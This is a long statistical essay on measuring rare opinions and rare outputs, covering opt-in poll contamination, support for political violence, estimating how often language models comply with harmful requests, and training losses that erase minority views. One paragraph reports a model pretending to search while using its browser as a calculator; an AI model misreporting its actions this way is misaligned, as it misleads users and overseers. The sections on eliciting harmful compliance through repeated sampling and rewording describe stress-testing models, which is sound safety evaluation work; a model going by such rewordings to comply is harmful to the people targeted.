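In the running example, some people might want to expel every follower of the other religion from the country. They would probably either refuse to answer or choose D, the same option as people who only object to having those followers as neighbours. The survey can't separate these groups. If everyone with the more extreme view either refused or chose D, their share could be anywhere from 0 to 7.85 percent.

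A model that answers in its own words can express such a view directly. But Grief-Albert and colleagues told their sorter to choose the best-matching option, so a sorter with the same instructions would probably count a call for expulsion as D. A researcher could add a category for answers more extreme than any option and measure how often the model gives them, but could compare that share with a human one only if a survey also let people answer freely.

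## Holocaust denial in two polls: why rare prejudice is measured badly

Surveys can also make a prejudice look much more common than it is. In an online poll in December 2023, 20 percent of American adults under 30 agreed with the statement "The Holocaust is a myth". Six weeks later, Pew put the same statement to its randomly recruited panel, and only 3 percent of adults under 30 agreed.

Chance can't explain a difference this large. Most of it probably came from people who didn't answer sincerely.

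### The two polls

The Economist/YouGov (2023) surveyed 1,500 adult citizens from 2 to 5 December. According to YouGov's *Increasing numbers of Americans say antisemitism is a serious problem*, the respondents came from an opt-in panel, whose members sign themselves up online. YouGov pays members in points they can exchange for gift cards or cash.

About 200 of the respondents were under 30. The College Fix's *Poll* reported that 8 percent of them strongly agreed with the statement, 12 percent tended to agree, and 30 percent neither agreed nor disagreed. Agreement fell steeply with age, to 8 percent among people aged 30 to 44, 2 percent among those aged 45 to 64, and zero among those over 65, according to The Yeshiva World. The Economist's *One in five young Americans thinks the Holocaust is a myth* suggested that social media might play a role, since the share was similar at every level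 of education.

Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* describes the second poll, from January 2024. Pew asked 5,140 members of its American Trends Panel five of the same questions, with the same wording and format. The share who called the Holocaust a myth was 3 percent in every age group. Among adults under 30, 23 percent said abortion should always be illegal or legal only in special circumstances, compared with 48 percent in the opt-in poll.

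Some differences between generations remained. Young adults in Pew's survey were less likely than older ones to say that Israel has a right to exist, so the panel could detect such differences.

Pew already had reasons to distrust young respondents in opt-in polls. In February 2022, it asked opt-in respondents whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. The true share rounds to zero, but 12 percent of those under 30 said yes. So did 24 percent of those who identified as Hispanic, compared with 2 percent of everyone else. Pew calls people who give such answers bogus respondents. Many want to finish quickly and collect the reward, and some may claim to be young or Hispanic to avoid being screened out.

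YouGov later found that its staff had relaxed the quality standards for people under 30 to get a large enough sample, its chief scientist, Douglas Rivers, told Undark for *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science*. He said about half of that group should have been excluded.

### How many insincere answers it takes

Let p be the share of sincere respondents who agree with a statement, b the share of all respondents who answer insincerely, and a the share of those insincere respondents who agree. The survey then shows

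observed share = (1 − b)p + ba

If Pew's 3 percent is correct, the formula gives the share of insincere respondents needed to produce 20 percent:

| How insincere respondents answer | Share of them who agree | Insincere respondents needed |
|---|---|---|
| Agree with everything | 100% | 18% |
| Pick "agree" or "disagree" at random | 50% | 36% |
| Pick one of five options at random | 40% | 46% |

The last row fits the poll best. The scale had a neutral midpoint and two degrees of agreement, and its 46 percent is close to Rivers's estimate of half. If so, more than nine in ten of the young people who called the Holocaust a myth didn't mean it. Any analysis of who they were would mostly describe people clicking at random. Random clicking would also produce similar shares at every level of education.

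The abortion question shows that the first row can't be the whole explanation. Even if every insincere respondent chose a restrictive answer, 32 percent of the group would have to be insincere to raise the share from 23 to 48 percent. If half the group was insincere, those respondents would have had to choose restrictive answers about 73 percent of the time. Either insincere respondents favored those answers, or the sincere young people on YouGov's panel were also more conservative than average.

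A few insincere respondents can make up a large part of one group. Undark cites a 2020 Pew study in which 4 to 7 percent of respondents in opt-in polls were bogus, compared with 1 percent in surveys with random recruitment. Five percent of YouGov's 1,500 respondents is 75 people. If all 75 claimed to be under 30, they would make up more than a third of the 200 people in that group and none of the older groups. That would fit the results for people aged 45 and over, almost none of whom agreed.

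### Why the error runs upward

Rearranging the formula shows that insincere answers change the observed share by b(a − p). They raise it whenever insincere respondents choose an answer more often than sincere ones do. When the answer is rare, almost any careless behaviour raises its observed share.

In the running example, suppose that 5 percent of respondents pick one of the four answers at random:

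| Answer | Sincere share | Observed share | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (glad) | 40% | 39.3% | −2% |
| B (indifferent) | 35% | 34.5% | −1% |
| C (uneasy) | 22% | 22.2% | +1% |
| D (should not be allowed) | 3% | 4.1% | +37% |

The total variation (TV) between the sincere and observed shares is only about 0.013, but the observed share for D is more than a third larger than the sincere one. The example's imperfect model picks D 1 percent of the time, so it now seems to give this answer a quarter as often as people do, rather than a third as often.

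The error can also be much larger upward than downward. Depending on what these 5 percent choose, D's share could fall to 2.85 percent or rise to 7.85 percent, the same limits as when 5 percent refuse to answer.

Pew's 3 percent may be too high for the same reason. If 1 percent of its panelists agreed with everything, the sincere share would be 2 percent. Pew's quality checks removed only four people from this survey, for patterns such as always picking the first or last answer. As with refusals, though, some people may have hidden their real opinion, which would make 3 percent too low.

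Pew also criticises the question, which it copied only to make the comparison fair. People tend to agree with a statement when they have no opinion or find it confusing, and the phrase "is a myth" is ambiguous. The subject is also so sensitive that some people might take offence, or use their answer to express a feeling rather than a belief. Random recruitment doesn't remove these problems, so they could have affected both polls.

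### Sampling noise in a small share

Insincere answers would distort even a survey of the whole country. Sampling noise is a separate error that shrinks as the sample grows, but it is also large compared with the share of people who hold a rare opinion.

How large it was for Pew's young adults depends on how many of them took the survey. In its methodology for the survey, Pew Research Center (2024) gives sample sizes for party groups and offers those for other groups on request. A separate Pew report on the same survey (Pew Research Center, 2024) gives a count of 879 Hispanic adults. Neither document gives the number of respondents under 30.

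The full sample's margin of error of 1.7 points implies an effective sample size of about 3,300 after weighting. If between a tenth and a fifth of the respondents were under 30, and weighting reduced precision as much for them as for everyone else, their effective sample size was roughly 330 to 660.

At an effective size of 300, a share of 3 percent rests on about nine people and has a standard error of

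√(0.03 × 0.97 / 300) = 0.0098

That is about one percentage point, or a third of the share. A 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1.6 to 5.6 percent, far below 20 percent, so the conclusion about the opt-in poll is safe. But the interval is too wide to show whether young adults are half as likely as older ones to deny the Holocaust, or nearly twice as likely.

The relative error of a small share is roughly 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of people who choose the answer. Reducing it to 10 percent takes about 100 such people, or an effective sample of about 3,200 if 3 percent choose the answer. For answer A in the running example, 300 respondents are enough to reduce the relative error to 7 percent.

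TV barely reflects this uncertainty. With 300 respondents, a model that matched people perfectly would still have an average TV of about 0.036 from the survey, only 0.004 of which would come from sampling error in D. If the model replaced every D answer with C, its true TV would be just 0.03. TV can therefore be low even when the estimate for a rare answer like D is useless for judging prejudice.

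Shares this small are common. Pew's January survey also asked about 20 policy goals, and for 17 of them, 3 percent of respondents or fewer said the government should not pursue the goal at all.

Adding respondents reduces the standard error but not the error from insincere answers. If 5 percent of people answer at random, as in the table above, their answers inflate the estimate of D by 1.1 percentage points. The standard error falls below that at about 240 respondents, and in larger samples insincere answers cause more error than sampling does.

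### Support for political violence

Political scientists have debated the same problem for longer. Earlier surveys put the share of Americans who support political violence at 8 to 40 percent, although such violence is rare. In *Current research overstates American support for political violence*, Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2022) ran four experiments with 4,904 people and concluded that the true share was far lower. Their median estimate was 2.9 percent, compared with 18.5 percent for the earlier estimates.

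A question developed by the political scientists Nathan Kalmoe and Lilliana Mason asks how justified it is for the respondent's party to use violence to advance its goals. The five options run from "not at all" to "a great deal", and researchers count every answer except "not at all" as support. Someone who picks at random therefore has an 80 percent chance of being counted as a supporter. If nobody really supported violence but 31 percent of respondents picked at random, the survey would show 24.8 percent support.

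In three of the experiments, respondents read a short news story about a specific attack. In one, a driver hit people with a car, and in the other two, a gunman committed murder. Some versions of the first two stories left out the political motive. Respondents then had to name the state where the attack happened, and Westwood and colleagues classed those who got it wrong as disengaged.

The table shows the share of respondents who called a political attack justified, and support for violence when the general question included a neutral midpoint.

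| Experiment | Failed the check | Attack justified: failed | Attack justified: passed | General question: everyone | General question: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car attack | 31% | 38% | 12% | 32% | 21% |
| Murder | 19% | 34% | 4% | 29% | 26% |
| Murder, YouGov panel | 19% | 28% | 6% | 23% | 19% |

In all three experiments, people who failed the check were much more likely to call the attack justified. When asked instead whether they supported the attacker's actions, on a scale with a neutral midpoint, they chose the midpoint most often in the car experiment, as people might if they weren't thinking about the question. Removing the political motive made little difference to support.

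The attention check accounts for only part of the gap between the old and new estimates. In the YouGov experiment, excluding respondents who failed the check lowered support on the general question from 23 to 19 percent. Among those who passed, only 2.9 percent supported the actions of the man in the story. Most of the drop came from asking about a particular murder instead of "violence", and someone can reject murder but still approve of milder violence.

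In the fourth experiment, respondents chose a sentence for a man convicted of a politically motivated crime, and their choice depended heavily on the crime. Almost half chose the lightest penalty, community service, when the crime was vandalism or protesting without a permit. Among engaged respondents, 2.6 percent chose community service for murder.

Disengaged respondents can also create false links between an opinion and other traits. In an example from Westwood and colleagues, a trait raises support for violence by 10 points among engaged respondents. If a fifth of respondents are disengaged, and most of these report both the trait and support for violence, the measured difference is 22 points. Similarly, insincere respondents who claimed to be young probably created the large gap between age groups in the Holocaust poll.

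Kalmoe and Mason, in *A holistic view of conditional American support for political violence*, called this criticism a straw man. Their book had used two dozen general and specific questions, and the share giving violent answers ranged from 1 percent for respondents' own physically aggressive political behaviour to 80 percent for the violence of the American Revolution. They agreed that researchers should discard answers from truly inattentive people, but argued that aggressive people are more likely both to miss a minor detail in a story and to endorse violence sincerely, so an attention check can remove real supporters. They also pointed out that the original paper's appendix had mislabelled the states.

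In *Reply to Kalmoe and Mason*, Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues answered that, besides excluding disengaged people, they had calculated the result under different assumptions about those people's views. In the YouGov experiment, the confidence interval for support among engaged respondents was 1.8 to 4.2 percent. The interval for everyone was 0.9 to 25 percent if support among disengaged people could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, and 0.9 to 6.9 percent if it was at most 20 percent.

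Kalmoe and Mason's objection therefore has some merit. The widest interval includes the old median of 18.5 percent, and ruling out that figure requires an assumption about people whose answers are unreliable. But the figure would be right only if most of those who failed the check supported murder, which is hard to believe.

Some of the same critics later made a similar point about attention checks. In *A Statistical Framework to Engage the Problem of Disengaged Survey Respondents*, Tyler, Grimmer and Westwood (2024) show that excluding everyone who fails a check can itself bias a result, because the check misclassifies some respondents and the remaining sample may no longer resemble the population. Their method corrects for these errors and still gives lower estimates of support for political violence than the published ones they reanalysed.

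### When people misread the question

Attentive people can also give a misleading answer if they understand the question differently from the researcher. In a University of Chicago survey in May 2025, about 40 percent of Democrats agreed that "the use of force" was justified to remove President Trump from office. *Support for Violence in the U.S*, a preliminary study from September 2025, put a similar question to 520 people and had an AI interviewer ask what they meant.

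A third of the Democrats agreed with the statement. Of these, 57 percent had legal means in mind, such as impeachment, and another 9 percent gave unclear answers. Some of the rest imagined a future in which the president refused to leave office. Only 17 people, about 8 percent of all the Democrats, seemed to think that violence was justified at the time. Some of their answers were also ambiguous, and one of them said that killing the president would not be justified.

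The 8 percent is a small share measured with a small sample, and its 95 percent margin of error is about 4 points even if the sample was random. The language model that sorted the interviews may also have made mistakes, though the researcher read them all. But the drop from 33 percent is too large for these errors to explain, so people who misread the original question probably inflated that figure.

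### What the remedies fix and distort

Random recruitment is good at keeping out people who take surveys dishonestly for money, because they can't sign themselves up. According to Undark, it can cost 50 to 500 times as much per response as a cheap opt-in poll. It misses everyone who declines to take part, and the overall response rate for Pew's January survey was 3 percent.

Sides (2024), in *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson*, warns against dismissing all opt-in polls. In the 2020 presidential election, they were more accurate than polls with random recruitment. The contamination formula helps explain how opt-in polls can do well on elections but overstate Holocaust denial. If 5 percent of respondents choose between two candidates at random, a candidate with 47 percent support appears to have 47.2 percent, but the same respondents can more than double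 the measured share of a rare prejudice.

Even when a survey recruits people at random, combining many questions can turn occasional mistakes into a large total. *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025* reports that in a nationally representative survey of 8,248 people, 35.6 percent said violence was usually or always justified for at least one of 20 political objectives. If people endorsed violence by mistake 1 percent of the time, independently on each question, 18 percent would do so at least once.

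Specific wording reduces misreading and makes people's answers comparable, but it narrows what the survey measures. A researcher who asks only about murder learns little about support for throwing stones. Westwood and colleagues therefore recommend asking about several acts of different severity. They also recommend comparing the results with support for the same acts without a political motive.

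Attention checks reduce the upward error without removing it. Suppose 36 percent of a group answers "agree" or "disagree" at random and 3 percent of the others really agree. A check that catches 80 percent of the random responders and wrongly fails 10 percent of the sincere ones would lower the observed share who agree from 20 to about 8 percent. If sincere people who hold the rare view fail the check more often than other sincere people, their views become underrepresented in the remaining answers.

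People who answer as a joke are harder to detect because they may read the questions carefully. Westwood and colleagues used a question about shark bites to identify 51 likely trolls, a third of whom had passed the attention check. A question with a known answer, like the one about submarine licences, can also reveal such people, but those who lie in response to it may still answer truthfully about the Holocaust.

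AI programs that take surveys could be harder still to detect, since they can read a story and remember the state. Westwood argued in 2025 that they threaten online surveys. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) questions the evidence that such contamination is real and substantial.

Researchers who compare language models with an existing survey can't add an attention check or change the wording, but they can calculate how much insincere answers could affect the results. If 3 percent of respondents chose answer D and 1 percent of all respondents were insincere, then between 2.0 and 3.0 percent of the sincere respondents chose D. If 5 percent were insincere, as is typical of opt-in polls, the range is 0 to 3.2 percent. In that case, a model that never gives answer D might match people's sincere opinions exactly.

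## How often a model gives a rare harmful answer

A researcher can put the same question to a model 10,000 times, which isn't possible with a survey respondent. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, did this with 313 harmful requests, such as one for help writing an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6 percent of the requests on a single try. In 10,000 tries at each request, it complied at least once with 74 percent of the requests.

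The percentages come from requests for harmful help, not survey questions, so they don't measure how often a model expresses prejudice. But the statistical problem is the same, because a small batch of generations usually contains no examples of a rare answer.

### One try and 10,000 tries

The models always picked the most likely next token on the single try and sampled their answers at random on the repeated tries. A separate language model, the judge, rated each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and an answer counted as harmful if it scored at least 0.75.

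| Model | Requests it complied with on a single try | Requests it complied with at least once in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

If a model complies with a request with probability p, it complies at least once in m independent tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. If p is 1 in 10,000, this probability is 63 percent for 10,000 tries. A model can therefore have a high figure in the last column even if it refuses nearly every time.

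The ranking of the models also depends on the number of tries. Llama-3.1-8B complied with fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but with more after 1,000 tries. This can happen when one model complies fairly often with a few requests and another complies very rarely with many. Suppose that, out of 100 requests, model X has a 10 percent chance per try of complying with each of five, model Y has a 0.1 percent chance with each of 50, and neither ever complies with the rest. After ten tries at each request, X will have complied with about three requests and Y probably with none. After 1,000 tries, X will have complied with five and Y with about 32.

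But X gives ten times as many harmful answers overall, 0.5 percent compared with 0.05 percent. The count of requests with at least one harmful answer matters if a malicious user can keep trying. The share of harmful answers is the relevant number for comparing a model's opinions with a population's.

### When no harmful answer appears

If a researcher generates m answers and none is harmful, the largest share of harmful answers compatible with this result at 95 percent confidence is the p for which (1 − p)ᵐ = 0.05. This is about 3/m, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

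| Generations without a harmful answer | Exact upper limit | 3/m |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who report operations without complications. In the running example, 3 percent of people choose answer D. If the model gives no D in thirty generations, its share could still be three times as high as people's, so the result doesn't show that the model chooses D less often than people do.

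The upper limit isn't an estimate of how often a model answers D. If one model gives no D in 30 generations and another gives none in 300, their limits are 9.5 and 1 percent, but they differ only because the researcher asked the second model more times. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using such limits to be cautious can backfire in later calculations.

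They recommend combining the zero count with a prior, which expresses what the researcher already knows. Suppose similar models give D about 1 percent of the time, and the researcher counts this as one D in 100 earlier generations. After thirty more generations without a D, the estimate is 1/130, or about 0.8 percent. Two standard priors meant to express no knowledge give different estimates from the same thirty generations, 3.1 and 1.6 percent.

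### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes a rare event easier to measure by drawing from a second distribution in which it is common. Each draw then gets a weight that corrects for the change. If t(x) is the probability that the tested model gives answer x, and s(x) is its probability under the second distribution, the estimated share of harmful answers is

estimate = (1/m) Σ hᵢ · t(xᵢ) / s(xᵢ)

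where hᵢ is 1 if draw i is harmful and 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average if the second distribution can produce every harmful answer that the model can.

Suppose a model answers the question about neighbours in its own words. It expresses opinion D in 1 percent of its answers, bluntly in half of those and politely in the other half. The table shows two possible second distributions.

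| Answer | Model's share | Balanced distribution | Weight | Lopsided distribution | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt D | 0.5% | 25% | 0.02 | 49.9% | 0.01 |
| Polite D | 0.5% | 25% | 0.02 | 0.1% | 5 |
| Anything else | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 50% | 1.98 |

With 100 draws from the balanced distribution, about 50 express D. Each has a weight of 0.02, so the estimate is 50 × 0.02 / 100, or 1 percent. Its standard error is 0.1 percentage points. Getting the same precision by counting D answers from the model itself would take 9,900 generations.

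The lopsided distribution also produces D half of the time, but about nine in ten batches of 100 draws contain no polite version. In those batches, the estimate is about 0.5 percent, half the true share. In a batch with one polite version, its weight of 5 raises the estimate to about 5.5 percent. The average over many batches is correct, but no single batch gives an estimate close to the true share. Sampling from this distribution takes about 2.5 times as many draws as ordinary counting to reach the same standard error.

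The researcher may not notice the problem. In a batch without polite answers, all the D answers have nearly the same weight, and the calculated standard error is only 0.05 points. The survey formula for effective sample size gives 50 for these weights, which looks adequate. The result falls to about 1 only when a polite answer appears. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) warn in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that a variance calculated from the draws is an unreliable check for this reason.

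They also estimate the number of draws needed as roughly the exponential of the KL divergence from the model's harmful answers to the second distribution. This estimate works when most harmful answers have weights of similar size. For the lopsided distribution it gives about 22 draws, but even 100 draws usually miss the polite answers.

Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, found the exact condition. An answer's weight, divided by the number of draws times the true share of harmful answers, must be close to zero for nearly all harmful answers the model itself might give. With 100 draws, this ratio is 0.02 for every D answer under the balanced distribution. Under the lopsided distribution, it is 5 for the polite answers, which are half of the model's D answers.

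### How much sampling it saves

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, drawing answers from a version of each model that was more prone to harmful ones. Their estimates matched those from ordinary counting with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that rate, 500 samples drawn without importance sampling would have a 95 percent chance of containing no harmful answer.

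The comparison is less certain for the rarest answers, because the reference was itself a count from 10,000 generations. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, that count has a 37 percent chance of being zero. Angell and colleagues excluded requests with a count of zero, which biases the reference upward. Among requests with that true rate, the remaining counts would average about 1.6 in 10,000.

Other researchers got much worse results when they reran the method. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) compared it with one of their own in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, using Llama-3.1-8B and 1,024 samples for each of three kinds of harmful request. The earlier method's average estimates from five runs were off by 31, 44 and 129 percent, and its effective sample sizes were between about 1 and 6. Their own method was off by 14 to 26 percent.

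In two of the three cases, the second distribution produced harmful answers less often than the model did. For hateful content, its rate was 1.9 percent, compared with 3.8 percent for the model. Counting harmful answers in 1,024 ordinary generations would have estimated the model's rate with a typical relative error of about 16 percent. The rerun therefore shows how the method performs with a badly chosen second distribution, not how well it can work.

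Another of their tests, which resembles the lopsided example, used a small story-writing model that produces a toxic story about once in 80,000 tries. With importance sampling, 45 percent of the stories were toxic and the effective sample size was 747. But across 40 runs, the estimates had a standard deviation of 3.7 in 100,000, three times the true rate. Counting toxic stories in the same number of ordinary generations would have given a smaller standard deviation of 2.9 in 100,000.

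The draws are also specific to one definition of harm. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the same draws, the error rose from 3 to 58 percent, because the second distribution rarely produced the milder stories that now counted as harmful. A researcher who widens the harmful tail from D to include the harsher C answers would also need new draws.

### Earlier work and closed models

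Two years earlier, researchers could do this only in a much simpler setting. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied models with one, two or four layers and outputs of a single token. They estimated how often a random input would make a given token the model's first choice. They calculated the true rates, which were between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, from about 4.3 billion random inputs.

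Each method could use only about 65,000 runs of the model. Importance sampling did better than extrapolating from the model's internal activity, and both did better than ordinary sampling. Angell and colleagues instead keep the input fixed and estimate how often whole answers are harmful, which is closer to the problem that opinion questions pose.

Their method needs access to the model's weights. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used only prompts and responses, but they estimated the probability of extremely long outputs rather than harmful answers. They found the length that a tenth of outputs exceeded, generated new prompts similar to those that produced these longer outputs, and repeated the process. After three such steps with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 33.5 percent of outputs reached 20,000 tokens, so they estimated the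 overall probability of an output that long as 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 3 in 10,000.

This took 3,700 model runs. Ordinary sampling would have found about one such output in the same number of runs. But the method varies the prompts rather than sampling many answers to one prompt, so it can't measure how often a model gives D to a question with fixed wording.

A company can also count rare behaviour in its own users' conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers had new models answer prompts from past conversations and compared the results with real use after release. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation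 and the real product, which a larger sample wouldn't fix. Rarer failures might not appear at all, since one that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

### Reading the tail of an opinion question

A researcher who can see a model's token probabilities doesn't need these methods for a survey question with fixed options, because those probabilities are exact. Sampling error in the estimated rate of rare answers is therefore a problem when the model answers in free text or the interface hides its token probabilities.

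| | Model weights available | Only responses available |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed options | Read the share from the token probabilities | Count answers, with a limit of 3/m if none is D |
| Free text | Importance sampling, or counting | Count answers, with a limit of 3/m if none expresses D |

A rate of harmful answers, even if measured exactly, applies only to one wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 requests 25 times, without trying to make the requests more likely to draw harmful answers. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated rate of harmful answers was about 1 in 10 million with the original wording and 28 percent with the worst rewording.

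Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the effect of wording, but new samples confirmed that the effect was large. In 100 answers to each of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11 percent of the original requests and 61 percent of the worst rewordings. A reading of exactly 0.01 percent for D could therefore be far from the average over all reasonable wordings of the question.

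### When false alarms outnumber harmful answers

With free text, a judge must also decide which answers are harmful. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a model that never complies would still seem to comply at least once with 63 percent of requests when each is tried 10,000 times.

The results for Olmo-3-7B suggest that the judge made fewer errors than this. It flagged at least one answer for only 17.9 percent of the requests. If false alarms are equally likely for every request, their rate can't be much above 1 in 50,000. If the judge was as reliable for Llama-3.1-8B, false alarms explain only a small part of its 74 percent.

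Generating more answers can't bring the measured share of harmful answers below the judge's false alarm rate. To measure a share of 1 in 10,000 with at most a tenth of it coming from false alarms, a researcher needs a judge that wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 100,000 harmless answers. By the 3/m rule, showing that a judge is this reliable would require testing it on 300,000 harmless answers with no false alarms.

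Importance sampling doesn't lower this floor, and it can make the errors vary more. In the balanced example, a harmless answer has a weight of 1.98, about 100 times that of a D answer. Wrongly flagging one harmless answer among 100 draws would raise the estimate from 1 percent to about 3 percent.

Having people read the flagged answers is much easier, since there are only about 50 in that example. To confirm the 74 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, they would need to find one truly harmful answer for each of about 232 requests. The confirmed figure would be a minimum, because the judge may have missed harmful answers to other requests.

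## Training on small samples: when the loss erases rare views

Sampling noise can affect a model's training as well as its score. A researcher can train a model to match people's opinions by using the distance between its answers and theirs as the loss. If that distance is estimated from small samples, the model with the lowest average loss may be one that never expresses a rare opinion.

Training goes wrong when noise raises some models' loss more than others'. If noise raised every model's loss by the same amount, it wouldn't change which model has the lowest loss. This problem is therefore different from the upward bias in reported Wasserstein distances (W1).

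Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues (2017), in *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients*, proved that W1 has this problem and KL divergence doesn't. The gradient is the slope of the loss, which the training program uses to determine which way to adjust the model. They recommend replacing W1 with the Cramér distance, which, like W1, takes the order of the answers into account.

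### Why the median replaces the mean

Suppose 3 percent of people hold a view, like answer D in the running example, and a model expresses it with probability q. On a yes/no question, W1 and total variation (TV) both equal the absolute difference between the human share and q. At each training step, the program draws a few human answers, calculates the share p̂ that express the view, and moves q slightly in the direction that reduces |p̂ − q|.

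Suppose 3 percent of people hold a view and the model gives it a probability q of 2 percent, so q should rise. With ten answers per step, 74 percent of the samples contain nobody who holds the view, and each of these lowers q. The other 26 percent raise it. The loss is an absolute difference, whose slope doesn't depend on the size of the difference, so the upward and downward steps are equally strong. Because the downward steps are more frequent, q falls to zero.

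In general, q settles where upward and downward steps balance, which is at the median of p̂. The mean of p̂ is the true share, but the median is zero if at least half of the samples contain nobody with the view. For a true share p and samples of n people, this happens when

(1 − p)ⁿ ≥ ½, or p below about 0.69/n

Training erases a view when the share of people who hold it, multiplied by the number of answers in each sample, is below about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). A view held by 3 percent of people therefore disappears if the samples contain 22 answers or fewer. With ten answers, a model that matches people has an average loss of 0.044, while one that never expresses the view has a loss of 0.030.

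On a question with four ordered answers, W1 adds up the absolute gaps between the model's running totals and the sample's, so the average loss is lowest when each of the model's running totals equals the median of that total across samples. The next table shows which model has the lowest average loss in the running example.

| Human answers per sample | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
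| 10 | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| 22 | 41% | 36% | 23% | 0% |
| 25 | 40% | 36% | 20% | 4% |
| 100 | 40% | 35% | 22% | 3% |

When each sample has one answer, the model always outputs B, the median opinion. Training with TV would make it always output A, the most popular one. With 25 answers per sample, the model outputs D slightly too often, because the median number of D answers in a sample is one. The median share in a sample is always within about 0.69/n of the true share, so the error is small for common opinions and large samples.

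### The theorem and the experiments

Bellemare and colleagues' theorem covers yes/no questions and has three parts. First, for every sample size, there are cases where the true gradient is 1 or −1 and the average sampled gradient differs from it by at least 0.27. Second, the model that minimizes the average sampled loss generally differs from the one that minimizes the true loss. Third, for every sample size, there is a population with some disagreement for which the model that minimizes the average sampled loss always gives the same answer.

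Larger samples do help, although the first part seems to imply otherwise. Bellemare and colleagues also prove that, for any given population and model, the sampled gradient approaches the true one as the sample grows. The bias persists only for models that are already close to the right share, and the larger the sample, the closer they must be. For a rare opinion and a sample of size n, they must be within about 1/n of the right share.

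One experiment compared three losses, KL, W1 and the Cramér distance, on a distribution with the outcomes 0, 1 and 10. The model had to give 1 and 10 the same probability, so it couldn't match the distribution exactly. Minimising the true W1 or the Cramér distance gave similar solutions. When each training step used a single sample, minimising W1 put most of the probability on 0. Measured by the true W1, this solution was even worse than the KL solution, although KL ignores how far apart the outcomes are.

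The model's restriction made the comparison more revealing, but it didn't cause the bias. With one sample per step, the average loss is a linear function of the model's shares, so it is lowest when those shares are at an extreme.

In a more realistic test, neural networks used 90 measurements of a recording to predict the song's year, between 1922 and 2011. Each song has only one year, so every target was a single sample. The network trained to minimize W1 did significantly worse than the one trained to minimize the Cramér distance, even when scored by W1.

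### Why KL and the Cramér distance are safe

KL divergence from people to the model avoids the problem because, on average, noise in the human shares adds the same amount to every model's loss.

The Cramér distance is the sum of the squared gaps between running totals, Σ(Pₖ − Qₖ)². In the running example it is 0.05² + 0.05² + 0.02², or 0.0054. If P̂ₖ are the running totals in a sample of n people, then

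average of Σ(P̂ₖ − Qₖ)² = Σ(Pₖ − Qₖ)² + Σ Pₖ(1 − Pₖ)/n

The last term is noise. With 25 people it is 0.018, more than three times the true distance, but it doesn't depend on the model, so it can't affect which model is best. Bellemare and colleagues prove that among distances that raise these gaps to a fixed power, only squaring them has this property.

The slope of the squared error grows with the gap between q and the share of the rare view in the sample. In the example with ten answers, each of the few samples that contain the rare view therefore pushes q up harder than each of the many others pushes it down, and the total pushes balance when q is exactly 3 percent.

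### The loss must average over many small samples

With one fixed target, the loss doesn't erase rare views. If 75 of 2,500 respondents chose D, the target for D is 3 percent at every training step, and W1 is lowest when the model answers D 3 percent of the time. Even a fixed target from 25 people doesn't systematically erase D. If one of them chose it, the model learns 4 percent instead of 3, and the difference is sampling error rather than bias in the loss.

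The loss erases a rare view only if the same prediction is scored against many small samples. This happens if the program draws a new batch of respondents at each step. It can also happen with fixed targets if there are many small groups that the model can't tell apart. Suppose 1,000 such groups have ten respondents each, and the true share of D is 3 percent in all of them. About 740 of the targets contain no D, so a model that makes the same prediction for every group minimises W1 by never answering D.

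The song experiment worked this way, since the network had to learn from similar songs. Survey data that split people by five or six background questions, like those of Huang, Li and Shao, would carry the same risk with W1 as the loss. (They used a form of KL.)

The simplest remedy is to pool the answers before calculating the distance. Bellemare and colleagues note that when there are only a few possible outcomes, it's enough to keep a running count of each. But pooling answers from different groups assumes that the groups agree.

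### When the model's answers are the sample

The Cramér distance is safe only if the model's probabilities are exact. Researchers who train a model on free-text answers have to estimate these probabilities by generating some answers and counting them, and the sampling noise in the estimates depends on the model.

Suppose the human share p is known and q̂ is the model's share in m independent generations. The average squared difference is

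average of (p − q̂)² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)/m

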